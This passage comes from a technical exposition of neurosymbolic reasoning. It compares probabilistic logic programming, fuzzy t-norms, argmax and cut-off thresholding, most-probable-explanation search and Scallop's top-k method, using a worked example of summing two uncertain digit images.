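where $m$ runs over the models of $T$ and $l$ over the atoms and negated atoms in $m$. For yes-or-no abducibles the weights are $p_a$ and $1 - p_a$, and the formula is the distribution semantics in another notation. For an image, only models with exactly one true label count, and only that label contributes a factor. Derived atoms such as `rain` have weight 1 whether true or false, because the abducibles have already settled them. The exception is the query, which has weight 0 when false, so models in which it fails drop out of the sum.

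Valentin and colleagues describe the same quantity without formulas. They treat a DeepProbLog query as a function that takes a complete choice of labels and returns 1 if the rules derive the query from it and 0 otherwise.

Writing the problem as a formula doesn't make it easier by itself, so the system then compiles the formula into a circuit, a diagram of additions and multiplications that ends in a single number. The idea is to replace every "or" with an addition and every "and" with a multiplication. This gives the right result only if the formula meets two conditions:

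- The branches of an "or" must exclude each other. Otherwise the addition counts some assignments twice.
- The branches of an "and" must have no atoms in common. Otherwise the multiplication uses some probabilities twice.

The alarm formula, burglary ∨ earthquake, breaks the condition on "or". The compiler therefore rewrites it as burglary ∨ (¬burglary ∧ earthquake), where ¬ means "not". Poole asked programmers to make this change by hand. The circuit is

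$$p_b + (1 - p_b) \times p_e$$

In Derkinderen and colleagues' DeepLog version of the example, one network computes the burglary probability $p_b$ from a video, and another computes the earthquake probability $p_e$ from seismic sensor readings. If $p_b = 0.7$ and $p_e = 0.01$, the alarm rings with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703. The earthquake probability doesn't appear in the burglary branch because a burglary sets off the alarm with or without an earthquake, and the probabilities of those two cases sum to 1.

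The formula for `sum(3)` needs no such repair. Its explanations already exclude each other, and each combines atoms from different images. All that remains is to evaluate the circuit with the network's numbers:

$$a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1 = 0.40 \times 0.30 + 0.32 \times 0.50 = 0.280$$

(The letters now stand for the probabilities of the atoms.)

The shape of a circuit depends on the rules and the query, while the images affect only its input numbers. Manhaeve and colleagues therefore write queries with placeholders, as in `addition(a, b, 8)`, and store the compiled circuits for reuse. Two digits from 0 to 9 have 19 possible sums, so 19 circuits cover every pair of images. In their largest program, a simplified poker game, grounding and compilation took 1.3 seconds per example on average, while running the networks and evaluating the circuit took 0.05 seconds. For harder programs, even a single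 compilation can be infeasible.

NeurASP calls an existing solver, CLINGO, to find the models and then calculates their probabilities, without building circuits. With ten possible digits, the addition program has 100 models, one for each pair. Two of them, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have the sum 1, so the probability of that sum is the total of their probabilities. Both systems produce the same probabilities for this program because they calculate the same totals in different ways.

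### The five sums

We can now answer the question about the two images on this approach. Multiplying the two vectors gives a probability for each pair of digits:

| | image 2 shows 1 (0.50) | image 2 shows 2 (0.30) | image 2 shows 3 (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| image 1 shows 1 (0.40) | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| image 1 shows 2 (0.32) | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| image 1 shows 3 (0.28) | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.056 |

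Pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal, and adding along the diagonals gives the outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| sum is 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| sum is 3 | 0.120 + 0.160 | 0.280 |
| sum is 4 | 0.080 + 0.096 + 0.140 | **0.316** |
| sum is 5 | 0.064 + 0.084 | 0.148 |
| sum is 6 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The most probable sum is 4, even though the most probable digit is 1 for both images. The most probable pair is (1, 1), at 0.200. Each of the three pairs that add up to 4 is much less probable, but together they have a probability of 0.316.

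The other four sums have a total probability of 0.684, so 4 is more likely to be wrong than right. A user who sees the whole table can tell this, and can also see that 3 is almost as likely as 4.

We can also use the table to update the digit probabilities once we know the sum. If the sum is 4, the probability that image 1 shows a 3 rises from 0.28 to 0.140 / 0.316 ≈ 0.44. The 3 goes from the least probable digit for that image to the most probable, because it pairs with a 1 in image 2, to which the network assigns a high probability.

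### Other operations on the same circuit

The circuit for `sum(4)` is $a_1 b_3 + a_2 b_2 + a_3 b_1$. We can reuse it to calculate other things by changing what the plus and the multiplication mean. In their 2024 paper, Derkinderen and colleagues show that this works for any commutative semiring. This is a set of values with two operations, ⊕ and ⊗, that behave like ordinary addition and multiplication in the ways that matter here. The order and grouping of terms make no difference, ⊗ distributes over ⊕, and there are elements that play the roles of 0 and 1. Some choices give the following results for `sum(4)`:

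| Values put into the circuit | ⊕ | ⊗ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "true" for every label the image could show | or | and | true: the sum can be 4 |
| 1 for every label | + | × | 3: the number of explanations |
| the network's probabilities | + | × | 0.316: the probability of the sum |
| the network's probabilities | maximum | × | 0.140: the probability of the best explanation, (3, 1) |

In Derkinderen and colleagues' sprinkler program, where the sky is cloudy with a fixed probability of 0.25, the grass is wet with probability 0.6. Replacing addition with the maximum gives 0.3, the probability of the most probable assignment that makes the grass wet. In that assignment, it is humid, the sprinkler is on and there are no clouds.

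Computing the maximum also requires the circuit to be smooth, meaning that all branches of an "or" mention the same atoms. Poole's problem with the most likely diagnosis shows why. With probabilities of 0.10 for a burglary and 0.11 for an earthquake, the circuit for burglary ∨ (¬burglary ∧ earthquake) gives burglary as the most likely diagnosis, because the burglary branch combines the assignments with and without an earthquake. Smoothing adds the missing atom to that branch, which lowers its value to 0.10 × max(0.11, 0.89) = 0.089, below the earthquake branch's 0.099. The result no longer depends on which branch contains the negated atom, because the maximum is now over complete assignments. Addition does not need smoothing, since the missing factor would be 0.11 + 0.89 = 1.

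Gradients, which measure how much the result changes when an input changes, also come from a semiring. Its values are pairs $(p, p')$ of a probability and its derivative with respect to some input, and its operations are

$$(p, p') \oplus (q, q') = (p + q,\; p' + q')$$

$$(p, p') \otimes (q, q') = (pq,\; qp' + pq')$$

These are the sum and product rules of calculus. For `sum(4)`, the derivatives with respect to the three probabilities of image 1 are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, which are the probabilities of the matching digits in image 2. Moving 0.01 of probability from label 1 to label 3 therefore raises the probability of the sum by 0.01 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.003. This calculation is also exact for larger changes, because no product in the circuit contains the same input twice. Habib and colleagues call such an expression a "multilinear polynomial". DeepProbLog uses these derivatives to train the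 network when only the sums are known.

### Why an image counts only once

Suppose that a rule uses the same image twice:

```
double(Z) :- digit(image1, X), digit(image1, Y), Z is X + Y.
```

Image 1 shows the same digit in both places, so the possible results are 2, 4 and 6, with the original probabilities 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. "Image 1 shows a 1 and image 1 shows a 1" has probability 0.40, because it is true in the same assignments as "image 1 shows a 1".

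A method that multiplies probabilities at every "and" would get 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. It would also give the results 3 and 5 a total probability of about 0.44, although doubling a digit never gives an odd number. The distribution semantics avoids this error because it assigns probabilities to abducibles and adds up the probabilities of assignments, so repeating an abducible in a rule doesn't change the result. But if the program refers to one photograph as both `image1` and `image3`, it creates two independent sets of abducibles, and the error returns.

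Fuzzy logic instead calculates the value of a compound statement directly from the values of its parts. Each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and a function called a t-norm calculates the degree of a conjunction from the degrees of its two parts. For degrees $x$ and $y$, three common t-norms are the product $xy$, the minimum $\min(x, y)$, and the Łukasiewicz t-norm $\max(0, x + y - 1)$. None of them matches the probability in all three cases below.

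| Statement | Probability | Product | Minimum | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image 1 shows 1, and image 1 shows 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 |
| image 1 shows 1, and image 2 shows 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| image 1 shows 1, and image 1 shows 3 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.28 | 0 |

No t-norm can always give the correct probability that two statements are both true, because that probability depends on how the statements are related. If each has probability 0.40, the probability of both is 0.40 if they are the same statement, 0.16 if they are independent and 0 if they exclude each other. *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (2013) treats this as the main difference between the two theories, since the degree of truth of a compound vague statement can be computed from the degrees of its parts, whereas a degree of belief cannot. Fuzzy logic suits a statement like "the road is busy", which may be more or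 less true. But an image of a digit either shows a 1 or doesn't, and 0.40 expresses uncertainty about which.

The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses a similar example, in which an atom labelled 0.3 gets 0.09 when a rule mentions it twice. It traces the problem to how a system assigns its numbers, and notes that probabilistic languages have it too if they attach probabilities to derivations instead of possible worlds. A score that depends on the derivation can change when someone rewrites a rule in an equivalent form. With the product t-norm, the usual value for "or" is $x + y - xy$, so burglary ∨ earthquake gets 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28, which happens to equal its probability. The compiled version, burglary ∨ (¬burglary ∧ earthquake), is logically equivalent and has the same probability, but it gets 0.1 + 0.18 − 0.018 = 0.262.

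The survey also describes how a completely true statement can become false when a system converts fuzzy values back into true and false. Under the Łukasiewicz version of "or", which adds the values and stops at 1, the statement A ∨ B ∨ C is completely true if A, B and C each have the value 0.34. If the system then converts every value below 0.5 to false, all three are false, and so is the statement.

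People use fuzzy logic with neural networks mainly because it takes little computation. A fuzzy system evaluates the formula as written and can skip compilation. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) points out that it also avoids the rapid growth in the number of possible worlds. The same paper notes that the designer must choose a t-norm, whereas probability theory has one standard set of rules.

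That choice can greatly affect results. In the DeepLog paper, Derkinderen and colleagues trained systems to judge whether a four-by-four Sudoku made of digit images was valid. When the rules were part of the system that made the prediction, probabilistic logic reached an average precision (a measure of how well it ranked valid grids above invalid ones) of 99.71 per cent. The product t-norm reached 99.69 and the minimum 99.23, but Łukasiewicz reached only 50.00, below the 52.71 of a plain network without rules. Training took 54 seconds with probabilistic logic, 44 with the minimum and 115 with the product, so fuzzy logic was not always faster.

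So a system can calculate the wrong probabilities and still give good answers, probably because a well-trained digit classifier returns values close to 0 or 1, where the methods give nearly the same result. For example, counting a probability of 0.99 twice gives about 0.98 instead of 0.99. The difference is much larger for vectors as uncertain as those of the two images here.

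## Thresholding first and deducing afterwards

If a classifier's probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1, summing over all assignments adds little, and a much simpler design is enough. The system turns each probability vector into a definite label, enters the labels as facts in an ordinary logic program, and applies the program's rules to derive the outcome. Several recent systems that connect a language model to a logic solver work in essentially this way.

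### The translator

*Neural Decision-Propagation for Answer Set Programming* (2026) lists atoms, constraints and probabilistic facts as the forms a network's output can take before a separate solver uses it. Thresholding systems convert the output into atoms.

Tsamoura and Michael give this design a general form, in which the network and the logic program are two black boxes with a translator between them. The network turns an input $x$ into a vector $n(x)$, and the translator $r$ turns the vector into the set of abducibles that count as true. With $T$ for the rules and constraints, the answer is

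$$\mathrm{deduce}(T,\; r(n(x)))$$

The translator does not pass the network's numerical outputs to `deduce`. The framework makes no assumptions about how `deduce` works, so it can be Prolog, an answer set solver or a conventional program that uses no logic. Facts known with certainty about an input, such as which cells of the chess board hold a piece, can go into $T$ without passing through the network. If the atoms violate a constraint, `deduce` returns the symbol ⊥ instead of an outcome. This is how the framework produces an answer, but Tsamoura and Michael use the network's whole output vector to train it.

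DeepProbLog is more similar to thresholding first and deducing afterwards than it looks, since each of the nine pairs of digits gives an ordinary deduction problem. DeepProbLog's answer takes all nine problems into account, whereas thresholding solves only one.

### Argmax and cut-offs on the two images

The two usual translators are argmax, which takes the label with the highest number, and a cut-off, which asserts every atom whose number reaches a fixed value. In the running example, the vectors were (0.40, 0.32, 0.28) for image 1 and (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) for image 2.

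| Translator | Digits asserted for image 1 | Digits asserted for image 2 | Sums derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| argmax | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| cut-off 0.45 | none | 1 | none |
| cut-off 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| cut-off 0.25 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Argmax gives every image exactly one digit, so the addition rule derives one sum. In this example the sum is 2, which has a probability of 0.200 and is only the third most probable, after 4 and 3.

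With a cut-off of 0.45, no digit for image 1 passes, so the rule never applies. Under the closed world assumption, the program then answers no to every query from `sum(2)` to `sum(6)`. A user can't tell whether the program ruled those sums out or lacked the facts to derive them.

A cut-off of 0.25 has the opposite effect. The program derives four sums, all equally true, and the only one missing is 6, because the 3 in image 2 falls short at 0.20. With the constraint that an image shows only one digit, the result would be ⊥. (Argmax can't break that constraint, but the top labels of different images can still contradict each other.)

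No cut-off guarantees that exactly one of the three labels remains. The largest of three probabilities is at least 1/3, so a cut-off of 1/3 or less always leaves at least one label. Two probabilities can't both exceed 1/2, so a cut-off above 1/2 leaves at most one. Argmax is therefore the natural choice for mutually exclusive labels, and cut-offs are better for separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph contains a hard hat.

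Eiter, Higuera and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering*, object to fixed cut-offs for another reason, which is that they ignore how a particular network's scores are distributed. Their system answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and its network scores each object for 96 combinations of size, shape, material and colour. They set the cut-off to

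$$\theta = \max(\mu - \alpha\sigma,\; 0)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the top scores on validation data, and the user chooses $\alpha$. If the top scores average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then $\alpha = 2$ gives a cut-off of 0.8. When no combination reaches the cut-off, the system falls back on a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. The classes that pass are only candidates, among which the solver then chooses. A second version of the system keeps just the top class for each object, which is argmax.

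### Why designers pass on definite facts

Thresholding needs one deduction per input, however many labels there are. It also leaves the choice of logic open, because a thresholding system can use any solver that accepts facts. By contrast, Tsamoura and Michael could not run their chess program in DeepProbLog, whose syntax doesn't readily support integrity constraints. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes a system that uses this freedom to choose a solver for each problem. A language model then writes the code in that solver's language and corrects it when the solver reports an error.

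Argmax also requires little of the scores, because it uses only their order. The raw scores behind the vector for image 1 were 0.357, 0.134 and 0. Multiplying them by ten changes the vector to roughly (0.88, 0.095, 0.025), but the top label is still 1 and the derived sum is still 2. With summing over assignments, the most probable sum changes from 4 to 2, so that method gives a good answer only if the network's confidence is about right. A cut-off also depends on that confidence, since image 1 now has a digit that passes a cut-off of 0.45.

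Thresholding also has the advantage of leaving a single derivation to inspect. Every answer follows from one set of facts, whereas in a system that adds up probabilities, the answer 4 rests on three weighted explanations. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, a 2026 paper on drones, uses a solver that works backwards from a query and returns a proof tree to justify each action.

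Systems that check images against regulations are built for similar reasons. In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) use a language model to break a safety rule into simple statements about objects, joined by "and", "or" and "not". An object detector then supplies the facts, with a confidence cut-off of 0.8, and ordinary code evaluates the rule. The researchers wanted explicit steps that people can verify, and rules that can change without retraining. In tests on food safety, construction, online content and advertising, the average F1 score (which balances missed violations against false alarms) was 78.7, compared with 51.9 when a model was given the rules as text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that missed detections become "silent gaps" in the facts. To reduce these, they have another model suggest different search terms until the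 detector's confidence reaches 0.8.

Language models often provide no vector to threshold. The model writes out one set of facts, and the solver receives only that set, even though the model might have written a different one. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) had models translate tax law and a taxpayer's circumstances into Prolog, which then calculated the tax. They did this mainly so that an auditor could inspect the program and be sure that it produced the answer, which is not guaranteed with a model's written reasoning because the answer may not depend on it.

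The program can also fail visibly, by not running or by taking longer than ten seconds, and the system then declines to answer. On 100 tax cases, OpenAI's o3 got 56 right and 44 wrong when it answered directly. With Prolog it got 75 right and 15 wrong and declined 10. DeepSeek-R1 got 74 right and 26 wrong directly, and with Prolog it got 38 right and 10 wrong and declined 52. For that model, Prolog mainly replaced both right and wrong answers with refusals.

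In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of tax cases but gave Prolog a handwritten version of the law, so the models only had to translate the cases. They also changed the amounts in the law and the cases to test how far the models relied on having seen the originals in training. On yes-or-no questions that require calculation, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98 to 73 per cent when it answered directly, but stayed at 95 per cent with Prolog. On questions that require no calculation, answering directly was more accurate than using Prolog, at 90 per cent compared with 81.

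Those results are consistent with Prolog applying the rules without error but being unable to correct a fact that the model has mistranslated. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) warns that in such cases a solver may "make the answer look more rigorous without making it more correct". The models in both tax studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help with the calculations. More importantly, the studies compare using a solver with not using one, so they support using logic but don't show that a system should discard the alternatives first.

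One commercial system does measure its uncertainty before deciding what to pass on. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an Amazon Web Services tool that checks a chatbot's statements against a company's policies. Three language models each translate a statement into logic, and a solver checks whether the translations agree. The share that agree is the confidence score. By default, all three must agree before the solver checks the translation against the policy. Otherwise, the system reports the statement as ambiguous.

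The check can catch errors that are hard to spot. In one example, a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. Two Claude models accepted this answer, but the solver found that buying discounted credits lowers the total to about $35.34, which anyone can confirm by redoing the arithmetic.

Requiring agreement reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 in 1,689 decisions, but it also reduced the share of valid statements that the system recognised from 28.0 to 14.9 per cent. An and colleagues consider this a good trade in regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than a referral to a human. The cut-off here is used for abstaining, which avoids the false "no" that the 0.45 cut-off gave for the digits.

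### What the translation discards

Suppose a second pair of images produces the vector (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) twice. Argmax turns this pair into the same facts as the original pair, a 1 and a 1, and the program derives the sum 2 for both. But the probability of that sum is about 0.96 for the new pair and 0.20 for the original. Argmax discards the size of the margin between the first label and the others, so no rule that runs after the translator can treat the two pairs differently.

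Thresholding also discards the alternatives. If someone later reports that the sum of the original pair is 4, the facts 1 and 1 are wrong, and the program has nothing from which to work out a better reading. With the full vectors, it could identify a 3 and a 1 as the best replacement.

A system could keep some of this information by multiplying the probabilities of the top labels and attaching the product to its answer. For the original pair, the product is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, which clearly shows that the answer is doubtful. In general, the product is a lower bound on the probability of the outcome, because other assignments may lead to the same outcome. It still wouldn't show that 4 is the better answer, because 4 leads only when the probabilities of three pairs of digits are added, and the translator has passed on only one pair.

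### When nothing is lost

For $n$ independent inputs whose top labels have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the assignment that argmax selects has probability $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. If this product is more than 1/2, argmax always gives the most probable outcome, because all other outcomes together have probability less than 1/2. Two images with top probabilities of 0.98 easily meet this condition, and 0.75 each is enough, since 0.75² ≈ 0.56. When the top probabilities are very close to 1, the outcome's probability is also close to 1, so omitting it loses almost no information.

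The rules can also make thresholding safe when the vectors are uncertain. Suppose the program reads the two digits as a two-digit number instead of adding them. Each of the nine possible numbers has only one explanation, so no probabilities need to be summed, and argmax correctly selects 11 as the most probable number, although the result omits its probability of only 0.20. The translator's choice of label also doesn't matter if all the plausible labels lead to the same outcome, as when a network gives similar probabilities to a queen and a rook but either piece gives checkmate.

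A small change to the question can remove this protection. If the program has to decide whether both images show a 1, argmax gives yes, but the eight other pairs all count towards no, which has a probability of 0.80.

### Twenty facts at 0.95

Problems can arise even when every single fact looks safe. Suppose that a building passes an inspection if twenty conditions hold, and that a network gives each condition a probability of 0.95. Argmax makes all twenty true, as does any cut-off up to 0.95, and the program derives that the building passes. If the conditions are independent, the probability that they all hold is

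$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So the building probably fails, even though each fact behind the program's conclusion is very likely true. With thirteen conditions, the probability of a pass would be 0.51, and the fourteenth takes it below one half.

This can happen even when the conditions aren't independent. Adams and Levine (1975) define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false, and give a theorem that the uncertainty of a validly derived conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Two premises with probability 0.95 each therefore guarantee a conclusion with probability at least 0.90. For twenty such premises, the bound on the uncertainty is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which guarantees nothing. The building passes with probability 0.95 if its twenty conditions always fail together, but never passes if each fails in a different twentieth of all cases.

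The extreme case is the lottery paradox, which Adams and Levine use as an example. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so a cut-off of 0.99 accepts as a fact that it loses. Together these facts imply that no ticket wins.

Rules with many alternative causes produce the opposite error. Suppose the inspection program lists twenty independent defects, each with probability 0.05, and a building fails if it has any of them. A cut-off of 0.5 excludes them all, and the closed world assumption then makes them false. The program does not derive that the building fails, although the probability that it has at least one defect is 0.64.

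A higher cut-off would help with the twenty conditions. For a pass to be at least 95 per cent certain, each independent condition needs a probability of about 0.9974, whereas a rule with a single condition needs only 0.95. The right cut-off therefore depends on how many facts a rule combines, and a translator that treats the rules as a black box cannot take that number into account.

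## Keeping several candidates and choosing the best explanation

Argmax keeps only the most probable label for each input, so the rules can't be applied to the alternatives. A system can instead give the solver several labels per input, use the rules to eliminate inconsistent combinations, and answer from the most probable combination that remains. The solver then has to search for one good assignment, but it doesn't have to sum probabilities.

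### A choice rule for each object

One version of the visual question answering system by Eiter and colleagues keeps more than one class per object. In their example, the picture shows a red cylinder and the question is "What shape is the red object?". The network mistakenly gives the cylinder a higher score for being blue than for being red. The steps below are theirs, with made-up scores.

The system first drops every class that scores below a cut-off, which depends on the distribution of the network's top scores. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the network scores an object 0.60 as a large blue metal cylinder, 0.35 as a large red one and 0.03 as a large purple one. The system keeps the blue and red candidates and drops the purple one.

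The system then writes the surviving classes into a choice rule, which makes the solver pick exactly one of them:

```
{ obj(1, large, cylinder, metal, blue);
  obj(1, large, cylinder, metal, red) } = 1.
```

Each class also gets a penalty, which the solver adds to the total cost if it picks that class. For a score $s$, the penalty is

$$\min(-1000 \ln s,\; 5000)$$

so blue costs 511 and red costs 1,050. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Minimising the total penalty over all objects is therefore the same as maximising the product of their scores, apart from rounding and the upper limit. (The solver needs whole numbers, hence the factor of 1,000. The limit means that all scores below about 0.007 cost the same.)

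The last ingredient is a constraint that some answer must follow:

```
:- not ans(_).
```

If the solver picks blue, the picture contains no red object, so the question has no answer and the constraint excludes that choice. That leaves red, and the system correctly answers "cylinder". With argmax, it would have found no answer.

The correction came from the question, which presupposes that there is a red object. "How many red objects are there?" does not, because zero is a valid answer. Both choices now satisfy the constraint, so the solver picks blue, which has the lower penalty, and the answer is 0. The same system can therefore report, from the same picture and scores, that the red object is a cylinder and that there are no red objects, depending on the question.

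In the tests by Eiter and colleagues, the extra candidates helped considerably when the network was poorly trained and made little difference when it was well trained.

### When the best assignment differs from the top labels

The solver searches for the most probable explanation (MPE), the single assignment of highest probability that fits the constraints and any observed outcome. An MPE is a complete assignment, whereas an explanation in the usual sense may leave some abducibles open. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) identifies this as the task solved when predicting the most probable output under background knowledge. In answer set programming, one assignment can have several models, so the task has two versions. *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2026) distinguishes them by whether the observation must hold in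 every model or in at least one.

Without constraints or observations, the most probable assignment is simply the argmax assignment, provided the vectors are independent. Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability of label $x$ for input $i$, and let $x_i^*$ be the top label for that input. Then for any assignment $(x_1, \dots, x_n)$,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x_i) \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x_i^*)$$

because no factor is negative and each factor on the left is at most as large as the matching factor on the right. Keeping the alternatives gains nothing here.

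Constraints and observations only remove assignments. Conditioning on them divides the probabilities of the remaining assignments by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. So, ties aside, the argmax assignment is still the most probable unless a constraint or observation rules it out. Yang and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku board on which the network doesn't clearly identify the digit next to a 1 as a 1 or a 2. The rules of Sudoku forbid a second 1 in the same row, so the solver has to choose another digit even if 1 is the network's top label.

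*Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (2024) uses this to show that applying constraints only at prediction time can't make a prediction worse if the network's top labels are all correct. If the constraints are true, the correct labels satisfy them, so the system keeps those labels. Summing over assignments has no such guarantee for outcomes. In the running example, if both images show a 1, argmax gives the correct sum of 2, but summing gives 4.

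When the argmax assignment is impossible, the best replacement isn't always obvious from the vectors. The penalties for the two images are:

| | digit 1 | digit 2 | digit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| image 1 | 916 | 1,139 | 1,273 |
| image 2 | 693 | 1,204 | 1,609 |

With no further information, the lowest-scoring pair is (1, 1), at 1,609. If someone reports that the sum is 4, the candidates are (3, 1) at 1,966, (2, 2) at 2,343 and (1, 3) at 2,525. The solver picks (3, 1), which assigns image 1 its least probable digit but image 2 its most probable one.

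This also shows the risk of combining the search with a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.30 would remove the digit 3 from both images, since its probabilities are 0.28 and 0.20. Only (2, 2) would then be left for the sum 4, with a probability of 0.096, even though one of the removed pairs is more probable at 0.140.

The search depends less on the network's confidence than summing does. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the raw score minus a number that is the same for every label of that input. If we multiply all raw scores by ten, and ignore the cut-off and the upper limit on penalties, the difference between any two assignments' total penalties also grows tenfold, and their order stays the same. With summing, the same change moved the most probable sum from 4 to 2. The search still depends on the relative confidence between inputs, so if the network is overconfident on only one image, the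 solver may change the wrong digit.

### The best assignment and the best outcome

In the running example, a system that uses only the best assignment, (1, 1), reports the sum 2. Adding the probabilities of all assignments that give the same sum yields 4 instead. Both results are calculated correctly, since 2 is the sum of the best pair of digits and 4 is the most probable sum.

De Raedt and Kimmig define a more general task, MAP ("maximum a posteriori"), that includes both. The user names the atoms of interest, and the system finds their most probable combination of truth values, summing over everything else. Naming all the `digit` atoms leaves nothing to sum over, so the result is the MPE. If the user names only the `sum` atoms, the result is the most probable outcome. *MAP Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2020) gives an algorithm for MAP and MPE that works with annotated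 disjunctions.

For someone who only needs the sum, 4 is the better answer, because it is right with probability 0.316 rather than 0.200. The best assignment has the advantage of providing a reading of the images that supports its answer. This matters if the system also has to fill in the two digits on a form, because the digits must then agree with the sum.

Some systems use both methods. According to *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (Rader and Russo, 2026), NeurASP sums over all models with the right outcome when it trains the network, but bases its answer on a single optimal model, found with penalties like those above. It would therefore report 2 as the sum of the two images, although 4 is the most probable sum under its own definition of probability.

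### Keeping the k best explanations

A program can keep the $k$ most probable explanations of each outcome, rather than only one or all of them. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) presents a language that does this. The language is based on Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog, and attaches a list of at most $k$ explanations to every atom it derives.

When several rules derive the same atom, Scallop pools their explanations. When a rule combines atoms with "and", Scallop merges their explanations in every possible way and discards any results that contradict themselves. After each step, it keeps only the $k$ most probable explanations. At the end, it uses weighted model counting on the remaining explanations, so it doesn't count overlaps twice. For the burglar alarm with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, $k = 1$ gives 0.2 and $k = 2$ gives the exact 0.28, rather than the 0.30 that adding the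 two probabilities would give.

In the running example, each increase in $k$ changes the answer:

| Outcome | Explanations, best first | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum is 2 | 0.200 | **0.200** | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| sum is 3 | 0.160, 0.120 | 0.160 | **0.280** | 0.280 |
| sum is 4 | 0.140, 0.096, 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.236 | **0.316** |
| sum is 5 | 0.084, 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
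| sum is 6 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

With $k = 1$, the best sum is 2, as with the MPE. With $k = 2$, it is 3, which neither of the other approaches gives. With $k = 3$, the result is the exact distribution, because no sum has more than three explanations.

A small $k$ favours outcomes with few explanations. If the network gives every digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 0.1, each of the 100 pairs has a probability of 0.01. The sum 9 has ten explanations and a probability of 0.10, whereas the sum 2 has three and a probability of 0.03. With $k = 3$, every sum from 2 to 16 scores 0.03.

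Li and colleagues describe $k = 1$ as the default but recommend $k = 3$ as usually a good compromise between speed and accuracy. They note that a sufficiently large $k$ makes the calculation exact. Valentin and colleagues object that $k$ limits the number of explanations, while the error depends on how much probability the discarded ones had. Their system tracks the probability it hasn't yet allocated, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of an outcome. The same method can be applied to the $k = 2$ column, where the scores add up to 0.920, leaving 0.080 unallocated. The probability of the sum 3 could be anywhere from 0.280 to 0.360, and that of the sum 4 anywhere from 0.236 to 0.316. These ranges overlap, so 3 may not be the more probable sum.

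Because Scallop shortens the lists at every step, it can also discard an explanation that a later rule needs. Suppose a rule requires that the sum is 4 and image 1 shows a 2. With $k = 1$, the only explanation stored for `sum(4)` is (3, 1). This contradicts the 2, so Scallop discards the merged explanation and returns a probability of 0. The correct probability is 0.096, from the pair (2, 2).

Without negation, the scores can only err by being too low, but negation can also make them too high. For "the sum is not 4" and $k = 1$, Scallop negates the stored explanation to get "image 1 doesn't show a 3, or image 2 doesn't show a 1". It keeps only the more probable alternative, which gives a score of 0.72. The correct probability is 1 − 0.316 = 0.684.

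For some problems, the user wants only one explanation. Li and colleagues use $k = 1$ for a maze game in which a network recognises the player, the enemies and the goal, and rules look for a path without enemies. An explanation of a move includes the cells on such a path and the assumption that they are free. The probability that at least one safe path exists may be much higher than the probability that the best path is safe, but the player can follow only one path.

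### Abducibles without probabilities

Abducibles have probabilities in all the systems so far, but not in probabilistic abductive logic programming. *Abduction with Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics* (Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues, 2021) divides the open facts of a program into probabilistic facts and abducibles. The system sums over the probabilistic facts as usual, and the solver chooses which abducibles are true so that the query becomes as probable as possible.

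Their example is the volcanic island of Stromboli, where two geological faults cross. An eruption requires a sudden release of energy and a rupture along at least one fault. Here is a simplified version that leaves out earthquakes:

```
0.7::energy_release.
0.6::triggers(southwest_northeast).
0.6::triggers(east_west).
eruption :- energy_release, rupture(F), triggers(F).
```

The program says nothing yet about the two `rupture` atoms. On the first use of the word, they are abducibles with probabilities, and Azzolini and colleagues set these to 0.5 for the southwest–northeast fault and 0.4 for the east–west fault in one version of the program. On the second use, they are abducibles without probabilities. The following table contains both calculations:

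| Ruptured faults | Probability of these ruptures | Probability of an eruption, given these ruptures | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| southwest–northeast only | 0.30 | 0.42 | **0.126** |
| east–west only | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.084 |
| both | 0.20 | **0.588** | 0.118 |

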